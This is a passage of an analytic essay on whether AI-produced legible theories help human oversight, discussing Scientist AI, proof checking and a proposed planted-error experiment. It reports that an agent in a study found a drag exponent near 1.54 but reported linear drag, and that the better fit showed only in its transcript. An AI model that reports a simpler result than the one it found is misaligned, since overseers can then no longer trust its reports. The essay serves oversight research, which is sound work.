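| Which rival formulas fitted almost as well? | No | The stored candidates and their scores |
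| Did anyone leave out data? | No | The full dataset and a record of exclusions |
| What do the variables mean? | No | Definitions and measurement procedures |
| What did the network compute when it proposed the law? | No | Tests of the network itself |

Missing data can hide a rule's failure. The Titius–Bode rule fails badly for Neptune, but a reader who saw it beside a table that omitted Neptune would have no reason to suspect a problem.

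Competing formulas also matter for oversight, because many can fit the same data almost equally well and language models often don't submit the best one they found.

### When a familiar law conflicts with the evidence

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, a study from September 2026, shows how an agent's report can differ from its analysis. Its author, Kargi Chauhan, built pairs of simulated worlds, one following a familiar law and the other a slightly altered version. For example, one alteration makes gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and another makes drag proportional to speed to the power 1.6 instead of to speed itself. The agent, a version of Claude Code, got a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to return a law.

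The table shows the four types of altered world that Chauhan considers reliable enough to interpret.

| Altered law | Runs that predicted well | Runs that recovered the true law |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In one drag run, the agent fitted the exponent and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported linear drag because that was simpler. The linear law passed both prediction tests, so neither the law nor its score revealed the better estimate, which Chauhan found in the stored transcript.

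In the gravity runs, one agent noticed that the orbit itself slowly rotated, which ruled out an exponent of 2, and estimated 2.30. But three of the four runs that found the right law failed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors in the constants built up over many orbits. An overseer who judged laws only by their predictions would have accepted four wrong drag laws and rejected three correct laws of gravity.

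The study doesn't show that familiarity caused the mistakes. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and only two of the completed ones used familiar laws, which is too few for a comparison.

A mistake like the one about drag could also mislead a verifier. Suppose the linear law and the true law agree at a wind speed of 1 metre per second. At 10 metres per second, the linear law predicts ten times that force, but the true force is about 40 times as large as at 1 metre per second. A verifier that used the linear law as its world model could validly prove that a mast able to withstand 20 times the force at 1 metre per second is safe at 10, but the mast would break at that speed.

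Scientist AI should handle this case better in one respect, because it would keep both laws and give each a probability. But its preference for short theories also favours linear drag, because an exponent of 1.6 takes more bits to state than an exponent of 1. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses this figure to argue that theories containing hidden agendas start at a disadvantage. The same penalty applies to the true law. If its exponent takes ten more bits, and each measurement favours the true law by 0.1 nats on average, it needs about 70 measurements to become as probable as linear drag.

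### Do the answers follow from the theory?

In ordinary equation discovery, the answers follow from the theory because the computer calculates each prediction from the formula. Scientist AI can't always do this. The equations of quantum physics are short, for example, but nobody can calculate the exact properties of a large molecule from them. The inference machine is therefore a neural network that learns from examples generated by the theories. The 2025 paper says the network's answers to particular questions "will generally remain uninterpretable", although users could ask for more and more detailed explanations. An overseer could therefore approve every theory and still not know whether a given answer followed from them.

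An overseer can compare the network's answers with the world model's predictions where exact calculation is possible. If the world model contains Kepler's law, for instance, the network should give Neptune a period of about 165 years. Random tests catch common discrepancies but easily miss rare ones. If the network departs from the theory on one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 90 percent chance of missing the discrepancy.

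The 2026 design tries to link the explanation to the answer more closely. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement in the explanation, the system calculates its answer from those probabilities, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, getting a model to report what it has represented internally. Some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, we can trust such a system when it is highly confident, because it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That depends on whether training worked as intended, which an overseer would still need to test.

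Another approach is to replace the network with readable code. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others presented MIPS, a program that trains small recurrent networks on simple algorithmic tasks. It converts a network's internal states into whole numbers or bits, then uses symbolic regression to write Python code that does the same job. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. When this works, people can discard the network and run code they have read. But the method failed on the other 30 tasks, even though the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

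If people keep the network and use the code or formula only to explain it, they need evidence that the two agree. A formula that predicts the world more accurately can be a worse explanation of the network. The law of gravitation that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their network predicted orbits better than the network did, so it described the network imperfectly. An overseer who wants to predict what the network will do next also needs to know the network's errors.

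### Is checking cheaper than redoing the work?

Testing a formula on existing data takes a computer a fraction of a second, while finding the formula may take days. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on a similar difference for proofs. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but simple, reliable hardware can check it even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy.

This reduces an overseer's work only for claims that someone has stated. Confirming that no better formula exists may require repeating the search, and confirming that the data are right may require repeating the measurements. A proof checker also can't decide whether the specification covers the harms that people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of that decision, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and writing its proof, but this is less true now that AI is much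 better at proofs.

Checking a formula's arithmetic, limits and fit, and any proof that comes with it, takes much less work than discovering the formula, but checking the choice of formula and the quality of the data can take nearly as much.

### Objections and replies

**Theories may be too large to read.** The Scientist AI proposal would divide a theory into many small mechanisms, each with a few variables, and let users ask for more detail about any of them. This would make each part readable, but a person may still be unable to follow thousands of interacting parts.

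Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that a world model could instead list what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The model for a driverless car, for example, could include the assumption that any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment. This assumption is short and easy to check, but it is so cautious that a car that had to be safe under it might hardly move in a crowded street.

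**Readable theories may create an illusion of understanding.** In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. A short formula could make this worse, because people can follow its arithmetic without noticing that a variable is missing or that the formula fails outside its range. Lay people who saw a simple price formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't.

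But a formula also makes the illusion easier to detect. A reviewer can write down what the formula should give for an unusual input, then calculate the result. If the result differs from the prediction, either the reviewer has misunderstood the formula or the formula is wrong. Reviewers can test a black box this way too, but they can't trace a mismatch to a particular term.

**AI may make discoveries that nobody understands.** Malone (2026), in the Physics World article *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. Insisting on legible theories would mean giving up some useful results, such as AlphaFold's protein structures, which scientists can check by experiment. People can sometimes check an answer they can't understand, and this distinction is important for oversight. For example, a computer can verify a proof too long for anyone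 to follow. That may be enough when the specification covers everything that matters, but without understanding the proof, people will find it harder to notice a danger that the specification omits.

**Scientist AI may not work, or may arrive too late.** One doubt is that a system that never acts can't run experiments, and observations alone often can't show which of two related things causes the other. In the 2025 proposal, the system suggests the most informative experiments for people to carry out. This is a reasonable answer, though it may be slower than letting an agent run its own.

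A system without goals can also become part of a larger system that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, and then follow the answers. Its designers acknowledge this and propose using a second copy to block dangerous requests. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends independent verification and operational controls around the system, which would help even if both copies shared the same false belief.

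The practical doubts may be more serious. In his introduction to an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and fear it will come too late to matter. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how the data is processed. But the July paper specifies that the Predictor must not start from an existing language model, because those models learn to imitate people. Training a competitive system from scratch would be very expensive. The paper also suggests adapting an existing model as an experiment, which would be a much cheaper way to look for early evidence.

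### A test with planted errors

A direct test would plant errors in AI-generated theories and count how many of the errors specialists find. The theories should concern invented systems from the specialists' own fields, with slightly altered laws like Chauhan's, so that reviewers can't find a mistake just by remembering the textbook formula.

Three groups would work on the same cases for the same amount of time. All of them could ask the system for any prediction. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the stated theory, and the third would see the theory, the data and the search history. Half of the cases would contain no error, so that the researchers could count false alarms. The others would each contain one of these:

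- a formula that fits the data but behaves wrongly at an extreme value
- a formula that looks accurate only because someone removed inconvenient data
- a variable with the wrong definition
- a network whose answers depart from the stated theory over a small range of inputs

The theory should help reviewers most with extreme values, and the search history should help most with missing data. The last error is the hardest test of the claim, because reviewers who can see a sensible theory may study it instead of testing the answers. If the second group finds fewer of these errors than the first, stating the theory has made that part of oversight worse.

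A fourth group would get only the data and have to find the law. Comparing their time with the reviewers' would show whether checking the law is faster than finding it.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose reviewers find 45 percent of the errors without the theory and 60 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 170 judgements of flawed cases, or 17 specialists reviewing ten flawed cases each. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble one another.
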